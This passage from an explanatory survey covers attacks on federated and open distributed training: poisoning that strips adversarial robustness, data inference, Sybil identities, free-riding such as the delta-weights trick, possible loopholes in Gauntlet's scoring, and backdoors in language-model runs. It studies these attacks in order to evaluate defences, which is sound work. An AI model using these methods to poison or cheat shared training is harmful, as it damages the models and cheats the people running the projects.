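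Clients can also poison a model to make it easier to fool. The usual defense against adversarial examples is adversarial training, in which honest clients include altered inputs with the correct labels in their data. Kim and colleagues' attackers undo this by training the shared model on altered inputs with wrong labels until it loses its resistance. They then train it on ordinary data to regain accuracy, enlarge the resulting update, and submit it.

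In the test above, adversarial training raised accuracy on altered inputs from 0.6% to 42.7% but lowered accuracy on ordinary inputs to 80.5%. After the attack, accuracy was 0.4% on altered inputs and 85.0% on ordinary ones, so an operator who measured only ordinary accuracy would think the model had improved. The attacker in this test was a single client that already had a model without resistance to altered inputs. In separate tests, small groups of attackers among 40 clients produced such a model within ten rounds, although with few attackers it lost some ordinary accuracy.

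In adversarial training, honest clients minimise the highest loss that a permitted change to each input can cause. A Byzantine guarantee would, in principle, limit this attack if it bounds the average of that loss, but not if it bounds only the loss on unaltered inputs.

### Participants who infer other people's data

Some attackers send correct updates and only try to learn what data other workers hold. Xie, Hu and colleagues (2023) classify such inference separately from Byzantine attacks in *A Survey on Vulnerability of Federated Learning*. The simplest case is the model from the section on data poisoning, which estimates a quantity x and has the gradient x − y for a measurement y. If x is 3 and a worker with one measurement sends −2, anyone who sees the message can calculate that y is 5. Real updates are harder to decode, but they still leak information about the training data, as Bagdasaryan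 and colleagues point out.

Secure aggregation hides individual updates, but participants still see each new version of the model. If the server uses plain averaging, a participant who knows the step size can work out the average gradient from the change in the parameters. If there are only two workers and he sent 1, an average of 2 means the other sent 3. With 100 workers, he learns only the sum of the other 99 gradients.

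The Byzantine guarantee doesn't address this harm, since it concerns the model's quality and the curious participant counts as honest. Robust aggregation can make the leak worse. Krum uses a single worker's vector, from which others can partly reconstruct that worker's data. Most robust rules also require access to individual updates, which secure aggregation is meant to hide. Norm-bounding is easier to combine with secure aggregation because, as Fenaux and colleagues note, clients can use zero-knowledge proofs to show that their updates are short enough.

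### One attacker with many identities

In a Sybil attack, one person registers as many workers. The Byzantine model lets misbehaving workers collude but treats their maximum number as given. *Near-Optimal Resilient Aggregation Rules for Distributed Learning Using 1-Center and 1-Mean Clustering* (2023), for instance, assumes that fewer than half of the workers are Byzantine and that they can't forge other workers' messages or make other workers faulty. An attacker can register false workers without doing either of those things, and enough false workers will exceed the limit. If there are 100 honest workers, the limit is exceeded once there are 100 false ones.

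Fewer false workers are enough if the honest workers' data differ in certain ways. *Robust Distributed Learning* (2023) proves that no algorithm can guarantee an error below a constant times

f / (n − (2 + B²)f) · G².

As before, G² describes how much the honest gradients differ, and B describes how fast their differences grow with the average gradient. If B = 1 and there are 100 honest workers, adding 10 false workers makes n 110 and the fraction 10/80, or 0.125. With 40 false workers the fraction is 2, and with 50 its denominator reaches zero, so no guarantee is possible.

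Lian, Zeng and Wang (2026), in *SoK*, measured how much adding attackers strengthens a backdoor. Earlier studies had reported that backdoors become stronger if several clients each train on one piece of the trigger, but they compared several attackers with one, so they couldn't separate the effect of splitting the trigger from that of adding attackers. In 875 training runs, adding attackers with the full trigger raised the backdoor's success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 percentage points on average, depending on the setting. Wherever Lian and colleagues had tuned the full-trigger and split-trigger attacks equally, splitting the trigger among the same attackers changed the success rate by between −16.5 and +18.5 points.

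The number of identities may matter mainly because it determines how many poisoned updates reach the server. In one setting, a single attacker who contributed four times came within 6.1 points of four attackers. If so, false identities would help an attacker by getting it selected more often.

A defence called FoolsGold reduces the influence of updates that resemble one another. Xie and colleagues explain that honest clients' updates tend to vary with their data, while false identities share a goal. When Dao and colleagues gave each attacker different data, FoolsGold did worse than plain averaging. On CIFAR-10, 86.5% of images with a fixed trigger fooled the model under FoolsGold, compared with 58.2% under plain averaging. Phones with the same software bug could also send similar updates.

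False identities can also defeat secure aggregation. If an attacker controls all but one of the workers in a round, he can subtract his own updates from the sum and recover the remaining worker's update.

### How the attacks compare

The usual guarantee in Byzantine-robust learning is a bound on the honest workers' average loss, or on its gradient, when at most f workers misbehave.

| Attack | Phase | Access needed | Does the Byzantine model permit it? | Does the usual guarantee limit the harm? |
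|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untargeted crafted updates | Training | Control of a worker's updates | Yes | Yes, up to the error bound |
| Data poisoning | Training | Control of a worker's data | Yes | Yes for general errors, little for errors on rare inputs |
| Backdoor | Training; takes effect in use | Control of a worker's updates or data | Yes | Very little if the trigger is rare in honest data |
| Adversarial example | Use | Control of an input, and a copy of the model or answers from it | Outside the model | No |
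| Client crafts inputs against other clients | Use | The client's own copy of the model | Outside the model; the client may train honestly | No |
| Poisoning that makes a model easier to fool | Training, then use | Control of a worker's updates, later of an input | Yes, for the training part | Only if the honest loss includes altered inputs |
| Inferring others' data | During or after training | Others' updates or successive models | Outside the model; the participant may train honestly | No |
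| False identities | Registration and training | Ability to register workers | Only up to f workers | Only up to f workers, and then as for the attack they carry out |

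## Open training runs: participants who cheat for gain

If a project pays for updates, someone who registers a hundred false identities may be trying to earn more money rather than damage the model. The Byzantine fault model puts this person in the same category as a saboteur or a broken chip, which becomes a problem when many participants have a reason to cheat.

### Byzantine, altruistic and rational participants

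Aiyer, Alvisi and colleagues (2005), in *BAR Fault Tolerance for Cooperative Services*, studied services that machines with different owners run together, such as a backup service whose members store one another's files. They divide participants into three kinds:

- Altruistic participants follow the protocol exactly, even when deviating would pay.
- Rational participants deviate if and only if this increases their net benefit, which is what they gain from the service minus their costs, including any penalties.
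- Byzantine participants may deviate in any way and for any reason. Their machines may be broken or hijacked, or they may value something the designers didn't foresee, such as harm to others.

The ordinary Byzantine model counts every deviation as a fault and needs a limit on the number of faults. Aiyer and colleagues call that limit "not tenable" when every participant may gain by deviating. Their own protocol tolerates at most (n − 2)/3 Byzantine members, or 32 out of 100. If members can save disk space by deleting other people's files, all 100 have a motive to do so, and a model that counts them all as Byzantine can guarantee nothing. In the three-kind model, rational members don't count towards the 32, but the designers have to prove that the service works despite those members' self-interest. One way is to design the protocol so that each rational member does best by following it exactly.

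If a member signs a promise to store a file and later signs a reply containing the wrong data, the two messages prove that it cheated. Silence is harder to punish, because a third party can't tell whether one member failed to send a message or the other is lying about not receiving it. Aiyer and colleagues therefore let members refuse service to anyone who doesn't answer them, and impose extra work on those who answer late.

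The model has two restrictions that matter for training. It counts rational participants who collude as Byzantine, and it requires a trusted authority to control who joins and give each member a single identity, as a university can for 500 students in a dormitory. Open training runs are systems that anyone can join, which Aiyer and colleagues excluded.

### Free-riders

A free-rider is a client that returns a plausible update without training, to get the finished model or a payment. Lin, Du and Liu (2019) introduced the idea in *Free-riders in Federated Learning*, where the free-riders have no data of their own. *Rethinking the Defense Against Free-rider Attack* (2022) gives the example of a bank that joins other banks in training a model for loan decisions, submits only made-up updates, and receives a model trained on its competitors' data.

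The simplest way to free-ride is to send the model back unchanged. This is the same as sending a gradient of zero, so it shortens the server's step just as a crashed worker does. Fraboni, Vidal and Lorenzi (2020) prove in *Free-rider Attacks on Model Aggregation in Federated Learning* that training with free-riders still converges to the model of the honest participants, which suits the free-riders because they want a good model.

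A server can easily spot a model returned unchanged, so free-riders disguise their updates, for instance by adding random noise. *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* (2025) describes a method called delta weights, in which the free-rider subtracts one earlier version of the shared model from another. In the first example of a training round, the parameter moved from 1 to 0.75 with a step size of 0.1. The free-rider calculates (1 − 0.75)/0.1 = 2.5, which is last round's average gradient, and sends it as its own new gradient.

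The delta weights attack does little harm to a plain average but can do more to Krum. Suppose the five honest workers again send 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.05 and 1.35, while two free-riders both send last round's average, 1.2. Krum gives 1.2 a score of 0.045 and the best honest value, 1.05, a score of 0.0475, so it selects the free-riders' value. The plain average is 1.06, closer to the honest average of 1.0. Krum's choice updates the model with an old gradient, which reflects no new data. In the next round, the free-riders' calculation gives 1.2 again, so Krum can keep selecting it until the honest gradients have moved further away.

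*On the Security & Privacy in Federated Learning* (2021) reports that an attack in which the free-rider claimed to have a large dataset "reduced the model convergence time by 50%". This presumably refers to a slowdown, although a shorter convergence time would literally mean faster training. The survey also describes free-riders who enlarge their updates to earn a bigger share of the reward.

### Gauntlet: paying for updates that help

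Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, describe an open run that trained a language model with 1.2 billion parameters over 20,000 rounds. Anyone could register, without approval or identification. The run used Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays participants in its own tokens, and an incentive system called Gauntlet. A participant called a validator judges the workers' updates as follows:

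1. The validator checks that each worker in a large sample sent an update on time and in the right format. It also compares a few of the worker's parameters with its own to estimate how many rounds the worker's model has fallen behind. Failing any check cuts one part of the worker's score, μ, by a quarter.
2. In each round, it picks five workers at random and measures how much each update Δ would lower the loss L on random training data: L(x) − L(x − βΔ), where β is a small step. It ranks the five and adjusts a long-term rating for each, much as chess players gain or lose rating points.
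3. It repeats the measurement on data that it had assigned to that worker alone. If the update helps more on the assigned data than on random data, μ rises, and otherwise it falls.
4. It multiplies the rating by μ. Payments grow with the square of the result, measured from the lowest score.
5. The 15 workers with the highest scores each contribute one fifteenth of the update. The others contribute nothing.

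For step 2, suppose the loss is ½(x − 1)², the parameter x is 2 and β is 0.1. An honest gradient of 1 lowers the loss from 0.5 to 0.405 and scores 0.095. A free-rider who sends a gradient of 0 scores 0, and a saboteur who sends −1 scores −0.105.

Step 3 targets workers who copy someone else's update before the deadline. A copied update can lower the loss as much as the original, but it was not computed from the copier's assigned data. If an honest worker does better on its assigned data in 80% of comparisons, its μ settles around 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. A copier does better only about half the time, so its μ and its score stay near zero.

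Squaring the payments is meant to discourage people from splitting their hardware among many identities. A worker whose score is twice as far above the lowest as another's receives four times the payment, so one strong worker should earn more than several weak ones.

Gauntlet allows deviations that would count as misbehaviour under the Byzantine model. Workers may use more data than assigned or change their training settings, and they earn more if this improves the update. In the first half of the run, the model learned faster per round than a conventional baseline. Lidin and colleagues take this as a sign that participants had made such changes. Some deviations went wrong, and they note that participants trying in good faith to earn more may send faulty updates by accident.

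### What Gauntlet would miss

Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that Gauntlet may not detect malicious behaviour at all, and that a worker can send one very harmful update before its score drops. To limit the damage from such an update, the system scales all updates to the same length before combining them, then moves every parameter up or down by the same small amount. A saboteur among the 15 can still reverse the direction in which a parameter moves when the other 14 updates nearly cancel out for that parameter.

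A backdoor is a likely example of the first gap. The validator measures the loss on random training data, where the trigger is rare, so an update that plants a backdoor and also improves ordinary predictions would earn a good score and a payment.

The test for duplicates also has a likely loophole. One person could register ten identities, train a single update on the data assigned to all ten, and submit slightly different copies. Each copy would lower the loss equally well and would have learned from its identity's assigned data. Training on all ten identities' data would reduce the advantage on any one identity's data, but μ depends only on which of the two measurements is larger. If the trick worked, that person could collect ten payments and fill ten of the 15 places.

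The evidence that Gauntlet works comes mainly from its developers. They report that scaling the updates "significantly reduced the impact of byzantine peers", which implies that some participants misbehaved, but they don't say how many or why. Their simulation compared an ordinary worker with one that used twice as much data and one that had fallen three rounds behind. It included no copier, free-rider or saboteur. The finished model scored about as well as the conventional baseline on three standard tests (71.4% against 71.9% on one of them), but nobody knows exactly how much data the participants used.

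*Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) used Gauntlet to train a much larger model, with 72 billion parameters, on about 1.1 trillion tokens (word fragments) of text. At least 70 participants contributed over the run, each expected to have at least eight Nvidia B200 datacentre GPUs. On average, 24.4 workers were active in a round and 16.9 contributed to the update. The system deliberately keeps spare workers ready and accepts at most 20, so the difference between those averages isn't a count of cheaters. On general-knowledge questions, the model scored 67.1%, compared with 65.6% for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B, though the two differed in training data and methods. The score shows that cheating didn't ruin the model, but it doesn't show that the checks caught any cheating.

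Other accounts of cheating on Bittensor come from people close to the network and give no numbers. The teaching site Learn Bittensor describes "lazy miners" who copy other participants' updates. TAO Daily's *From Exploits to Excellence* reports that participants in another training project on the network found the test data and trained on them. An earlier project's rules let participants hoard their models instead of sharing them, and *Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) reports that giving the whole reward to the winner encouraged this.

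Participants also have to trust whoever controls the payments. BTC-ECHO's *Schwere Vorwürfe gegen Bittensor* reported in April 2026 that Covenant AI, the company behind the 72-billion-parameter model, was leaving the network. The company alleged that a co-founder of Bittensor had far more control than the public was told and that token payments to its projects had been suspended. BTC-ECHO had no independent confirmation of these claims.

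### INTELLECT-2: checking the computation

*INTELLECT-2* (Jaghouar, Mattern and colleagues, 2025) describes a training run by the company Prime Intellect that gave outsiders a narrower job. The run used reinforcement learning, in which a model writes answers to mathematics and programming problems and training makes rewarded answers more likely. Outside contributors generated the answers, and a trusted cluster computed every gradient. At worst, a contributor could supply bad training data, but it couldn't send an arbitrary gradient, so it was more like a data poisoner than a Byzantine worker.

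The contributors had to run a model with 32 billion parameters, and someone could save money by running a smaller one. To prevent this, each contributor submits a fingerprint of the model's internal values along with its answers. A trusted validator runs the correct model over the finished text and compares the values. This is up to 100 times faster than writing the text, because the model can process all the words at once. The comparison tolerates the small rounding differences between types of GPU. Validators make several other checks:

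| Check | Cheating it targets |
|---|---|
| The internal values match the fingerprint | Running a compressed or altered model |
| The chosen words have the expected range of probabilities | Writing with a small model and using the large one only for the fingerprint |
| The answer reaches the maximum length or stops at a plausible point | Cutting answers short to save computation |
| A fixed formula determines which problems the contributor gets | Choosing easy problems |
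| Rewards and other reported numbers lie within set limits | Reporting absurd values |

Validators check a random selection of answers, and contributors don't know which ones. If a file fails the check, the contributor loses its deposit and its place in the run.

Prime Intellect claimed at the launch that the fingerprints would let anyone in the world take part. The fingerprints address the most obvious way to save money, but the other checks leave gaps. Contributors' own machines run the tests that decide whether a program is correct, and the check on reported rewards covers only their range. If nobody recomputes the reward, a contributor could report 1 for a wrong answer. The formula also determines which problems a contributor works on but not which answers they submit, so a saboteur could generate many genuine answers and submit only those that teach the model a bad habit.

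Bad answers can do serious harm in a similar system where participants share answers directly and train on them. *Hail to the Thief* (2025) reports experiments in which an attacker who only shared crafted answers could poison more than 60% of the honest models' output within 20 rounds. One proposed defence checks how probable each answer is under the model, much like one of Prime Intellect's checks.

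A run from July 2026 checked software instead of results. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, trained a model with 8.6 billion parameters over 40 days on 330 contributed machines, mostly with consumer GPUs. Each contributor held only one part of the model, so a free-rider couldn't obtain the whole model just by joining. A central program called the Authorizer verified each machine's software before admitting it. But a machine can run the right software on a faulty chip, and someone who controls the machine may find a way to alter the software after admission.

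### Whom a penalty deters

Suppose honest work on a batch costs a contributor c and earns a payment r. Validators check a share p of all batches, and a contributor who fails loses the payment and a deposit S. If the checks catch every cheat they examine, honesty pays more whenever

p · (r + S) > c.

If c is 1, r is 1.5 and validators check 5% of batches, the deposit must exceed 18.5. Validators can check fewer batches if the deposit is larger, so checking takes much less computation than repeating all the work.

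For self-interested participants, this is a good solution as long as the check measures what the project needs and cheaters are actually penalized. But He and Li (2022), in *Contract Enforcement and Decentralized Consensus*, found that more than 75% of Byzantine actions on Ethereum had escaped the penalty meant to deter them. Ethereum doesn't train models, but this is independent evidence about the same kind of penalty. If only a quarter of the detected cheats in the example led to any loss, r + S would have to exceed 80 instead of 20.

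Penalties may also lead owners to guard against accidental faults. INTELLECT-2's contributors verify a checksum of each model they download, because they could lose their deposit for using corrupted parameters. Gauntlet stops using a worker whose updates get worse, whatever the reason. Neither system is likely to detect a GPU that miscalculates once in 100 million operations, and the owner can't repair an undetected fault. Large deposits may also deter honest people from joining, since they could lose the deposit through a hardware fault.

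Saboteurs are the hardest to deter, because they may value the damage more than the deposit they would lose. They can also work honestly until they have a high rating, collect payments that help cover the lost deposit, and then send the harmful update. An open project therefore still needs a limit on how much any one participant can change the model, and some way to stop one person from taking most of the places.

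## How surveys and standards define the terms

Machine learning researchers haven't adopted the 2004 fault taxonomy's definition of "Byzantine", and they use the word in four ways: for any arbitrary behaviour, for hostile behaviour only, for attacks that make a model worse in general, and for every kind of poisoning. A free-rider who resends last round's gradient is therefore Byzantine by some published definitions and not by others, because he departs from the procedure but wants a good model. Faulty chips and backdoors are just as hard to classify.

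### Any arbitrary behaviour

The broadest usage is the closest to the 1982 paper. Fang and colleagues, for example, use "Byzantine failures" for both system failures and adversarial manipulation. *Swarm Oracle* (2025), which describes robots that vote on what they have observed, uses "Byzantine" for "both faults and attacks", and its design does not distinguish between them. Its usage even includes not voting, which is one of the attacks it tests.

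This usage suits proofs, which don't depend on why a worker sent a bad message. But readers can't tell from the word "Byzantine" which causes anyone has tested. An engineer who reads that a method withstands Byzantine failures may assume that its developers tested it on defective chips, when they probably tested it only on simulated attackers. The cause can also matter in a system designed to tolerate faults regardless of cause. *Swarm Oracle* treats accidental faults as temporary because it assumes that the robots will recover, but it doesn't assume this of attackers.

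*Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) keeps the broad term and names two kinds within it. It studies groups of language models that exchange answers, not training. A "faulty" agent follows the protocol but gives wrong answers because of internal errors or limited ability, while an "adversarial" agent ignores the protocol. The other agents can't tell the two apart. The definition lists sending inconsistent information to different neighbours only under adversarial agents, which fits software better than hardware, since a broken clock can also send different readings to different neighbours.

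Other works switch between terms. *Adversarial Robustness in Distributed Quantum Machine Learning* (2025) has a section headed "Byzantine Attacks" that opens by defining "Byzantine faults" as "failures in a distributed system". The 2004 taxonomy gives "attack", "fault" and "failure" different meanings.

The paper by Boudou and colleagues that proved a gap between Byzantine workers and poisoned data also mixes the language of failure and attack. The published version heads its threat model "Byzantine failures" and defines it by what workers can do. Its introduction lists even hardware failure among "adversarial misbehaviors", and it later calls Byzantine failures and data poisoning "the two attack types". The lay summary starts with devices that "malfunction or get hacked", then sorts all of them into data poisoners and "Byzantine attackers", who "spy on communications and break all the rules".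 A device that merely malfunctions fits neither description. The wording doesn't affect the theorems, which don't depend on intent, but someone who read only the lay summary would think the result was about hackers.

### Hostile behaviour only

*Communication with Adversarial Users* (2026), a survey of information theory, uses "Byzantine" for malicious participants. In its account of distributed learning, Byzantine users may "intentionally manipulate local updates" or falsify sensor measurements.

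Assuming an enemy is a good way to find the worst case. People who protect a system also have to consider an enemy's goals and resources, which a broken chip doesn't have. The survey covers which functions a receiver can still compute reliably when some users lie. Its results can also be relevant when nobody is lying, because a broken sensor can report the same false values as a liar. An operator who trusts everyone with access to the machines may miss this and conclude that results about Byzantine users are irrelevant. Driscoll and colleagues describe engineers who thought the whole problem was a myth, and those engineers may have made the same mistake.

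### Attacks that make the model worse in general

The survey by Avent and colleagues, usually cited as Kairouz and others (2021), is the most influential source for a narrower usage. It discusses Byzantine attacks under model poisoning, where clients send manipulated updates. It starts from the broad idea that faults can produce arbitrary outputs, but describes Byzantine attacks as "worst-case untargeted attacks on a given set of compute nodes".

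A separate part of the survey deals with "non-malicious failure modes", of which it discusses three:

- Clients fail to report, or report too late.
- A bug spoils the data before training, for instance by inverting the pixels of every image.
- Updates are noisy because of the network, a poor camera or labels that users entered by mistake.

Avent and colleagues consider non-malicious failures generally less damaging than attacks but potentially more common. They write that noisy updates and data "can be viewed as mild forms" of poisoning. Defences against attackers should therefore also work against these failures, though such defences may require too much computation.

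Failures are worth distinguishing from attacks mainly because accidents have remedies that would not stop an attacker. To allow for phones dropping out, the server can select more of them than it needs. If engineers suspect a bug in the data, they can train a model to generate similar examples without revealing anyone's real ones, then check those for inverted pixels.

Several later papers use "Byzantine" to mean untargeted attacks. *FL-CLEANER* (2025) uses it for untargeted poisoning through either data or updates, and calls targeted poisoning "backdoor attacks". *FedSV* (2025) also lists Byzantine and backdoor attacks separately. *Power to the Clients* (2025) distinguishes Byzantine, backdoor and collusion attacks. A reader could infer from this list that Byzantine workers don't collude, but in Blanchard and colleagues' work they do.

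The formal definitions are often broader than the names suggest. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (2025) describes "untargeted model poisoning attacks, commonly referred to as Byzantine attacks", but its formula lets a Byzantine client send any value, including an update that plants a backdoor. Untargeted and backdoor attacks then differ only in the attacker's goal, which the server can't observe.

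Avent and colleagues describe a continuum between targeted and untargeted attacks. For example, an attack aimed at one feature makes the model worse on every test image if all the images have that feature. They also warn that the terms have a different meaning in work on adversarial examples, where an attack is targeted if it is meant to produce one particular wrong answer and untargeted if any wrong answer will do.

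Confusing "arbitrary" with "random" is a more serious mistake. According to *Federated Learning* (2024), a survey of attacks and defences, Byzantine attacks try to prevent convergence "by uploading random updates". "Arbitrary" means that a worker can send anything, and random numbers are one of the milder choices. In MNIST tests by Fang and colleagues, Krum withstood random noise but not crafted updates.

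### Every kind of poisoning

In other works, "Byzantine attack" includes false data, false updates and backdoors. In *Data Quality in Edge Machine Learning* (2024), Belgoumri, Bouadjenek and colleagues classify Byzantine attacks by whether they change the data or the model, and by whether they degrade performance or induce a specific behaviour. *FedThief* (2025) also separates attacks on data from attacks on updates. It classes backdoors as a type of data poisoning, although the 2018 backdoor of Bagdasaryan and colleagues relied on an enlarged update.

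This usage is consistent with the mathematics, since a Byzantine worker can carry out all of these attacks, and it is convenient for operators, who have to deal with them. But readers may take "robust to Byzantine attacks" to include backdoors when the guarantee limits only the honest workers' average loss.

*On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning* uses the term "Byzantine attacks" in two ways. Its abstract lists "byzantine attacks, poisoning, and Sybil attacks" as if they were separate, but its section on Byzantine attacks defines them as "a broad category of malicious or faulty behaviors" that includes poisoning, false identities and backdoors. The survey also classes dropping out and replying late as attacks with "disruptive" intent, while Avent and colleagues treat both as ordinary failures of unreliable devices.

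A shared name can also lead writers to apply a result in a setting where it doesn't hold. Belgoumri and colleagues write that the Byzantine generals' problem is unsolvable if a third of the generals are traitors, and that defences in federated learning are "still subject to this fundamental threshold". Yet they report that Krum tolerates nearly half. The Krum figure is right for training with a trusted server, where the one-third limit doesn't apply. They also write that Farhadkhani and colleagues can construct equivalent poisoned data "from any model poisoning attack", but the proof covers only convex losses and false gradients that converge.

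Attack names can be just as unreliable. In *FedGuard* (2025), Byzantine clients carry out seven attacks, including flipped labels and a backdoor. *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* also tests flipped labels but doesn't count them as Byzantine. *FedGuard* describes the attack of Baruch and colleagues as adding a small amount of Gaussian noise, but in the original all attackers shift their values in the same direction. Suppose 20 of 100 workers deviate by one standard deviation. A common shift moves the plain average by 0.2 standard deviations, whereas independent noise typically moves it by about 0.045, because most of it cancels out. If the experiments followed the description, they tested a much weaker attack than the original.

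The table sorts these works by their main usage and gives two cases on which the usages differ.

| What "Byzantine" covers | Works | Does a faulty chip count? | Does a backdoor count? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any arbitrary behaviour | Fang and colleagues; Boudou and colleagues (paper); *Swarm Oracle*; *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults*; *Adversarial Robustness in Distributed Quantum Machine Learning* | Yes | Yes |
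| Hostile behaviour only | *Communication with Adversarial Users*; Boudou and colleagues (lay summary) | No | Yes |
| Untargeted poisoning only, in most cases through updates | Avent and colleagues; *FL-CLEANER*; *FedSV*; *Power to the Clients*; *Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering*; *Federated Learning* | No | Not by name, though often by the formula |
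| All poisoning | Belgoumri and colleagues; *On the Security and Privacy of Federated Learning*; *FedThief*; *FedGuard* | Only where the definition mentions faults | Yes |

### Six questions to ask of any claim

Readers can infer so little from the word "Byzantine" that it is safer to look up a paper's assumptions first. Avent and colleagues list several attacker characteristics that a paper should state, and most of the questions below are based on them.

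1. What may a misbehaving worker send? It might be any vector, only gradients of corrupted data, or nothing at all. The formula is a better guide than the name. If workers also send messages to one another, check whether they can equivocate.

2. What does it know? An attacker may see only the model's answers, an outdated copy of its parameters, or the current ones. In federated learning, attackers usually have at least an old copy. Whether they also know the aggregation rule and the honest updates is a separate matter.

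3. Do the workers collude or adapt? They can coordinate within a round, or a client from an early round can pass on what it learned to one that takes part later. An attacker who only poisons data in advance can't adapt, and neither can a phone that takes part only once, unless it has accomplices.

4. How many misbehave, and out of what total? A share of all clients isn't the same as a share of each round. If 1% of a large population is malicious and the server picks 100 clients at random, the average is one per round, but about 2% of rounds include four or more. A rule that tolerates three would then be outside its guarantee in roughly 18 of 1,000 rounds. In networks without a server, the limit may apply to each machine's neighbours. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* uses such a limit, F, on the number of Byzantine neighbours. On a ring of 100 agents where each hears from the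 two on either side, F = 1 permits 20 evenly spaced Byzantine agents but not two next to each other.

5. Is the set of misbehaving workers fixed? If it is, the server can learn over time which workers to distrust. If it can change, a limit of one per round still lets each of ten workers misbehave once within ten rounds. A defence that relies on workers' past gradients may then find false ones in every worker's history.

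6. What harm does the result limit? It may be the honest workers' average loss, the distance from their average gradient, or the error on new data. Many papers prove no limit and only measure accuracy under particular attacks, in which case the list of attacks matters more than the word "robust".

### An example from 2025

*FedSV* (*Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning via Shapley Value*) describes a more specific attack scenario than the arbitrary updates its title might suggest. The Shapley value is a measure from game theory of how much each member contributes to a group's result.

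The attacker adds his own devices or takes over healthy ones, so he can presumably send any update. He knows the aggregation rule, which the paper assumes in the interest of transparency. In an extreme case he also knows the training data and local models of some clients, which is still less than El Mhamdi and colleagues' omniscient attacker knows. The malicious clients collude, but the scenario doesn't specify whether they adapt from round to round. It gives their number only as "a fraction" of the clients, so a reader has to look for the actual share in the experiments.

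The set of compromised clients can change, because the attacker may compromise clients for a particular round, especially "at the beginning of learning". Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that early backdoors fade faster, so a test that used only early attacks would be too easy for a defence to pass.

The paper lists backdoors separately from Byzantine attacks, then focuses on backdoors as the most realistic attack. Good results against backdoors would not by themselves justify the title under any usage that includes untargeted attacks. The method would also have to withstand updates designed to lower the model's overall accuracy, sent by attackers who know how it calculates each client's contribution.
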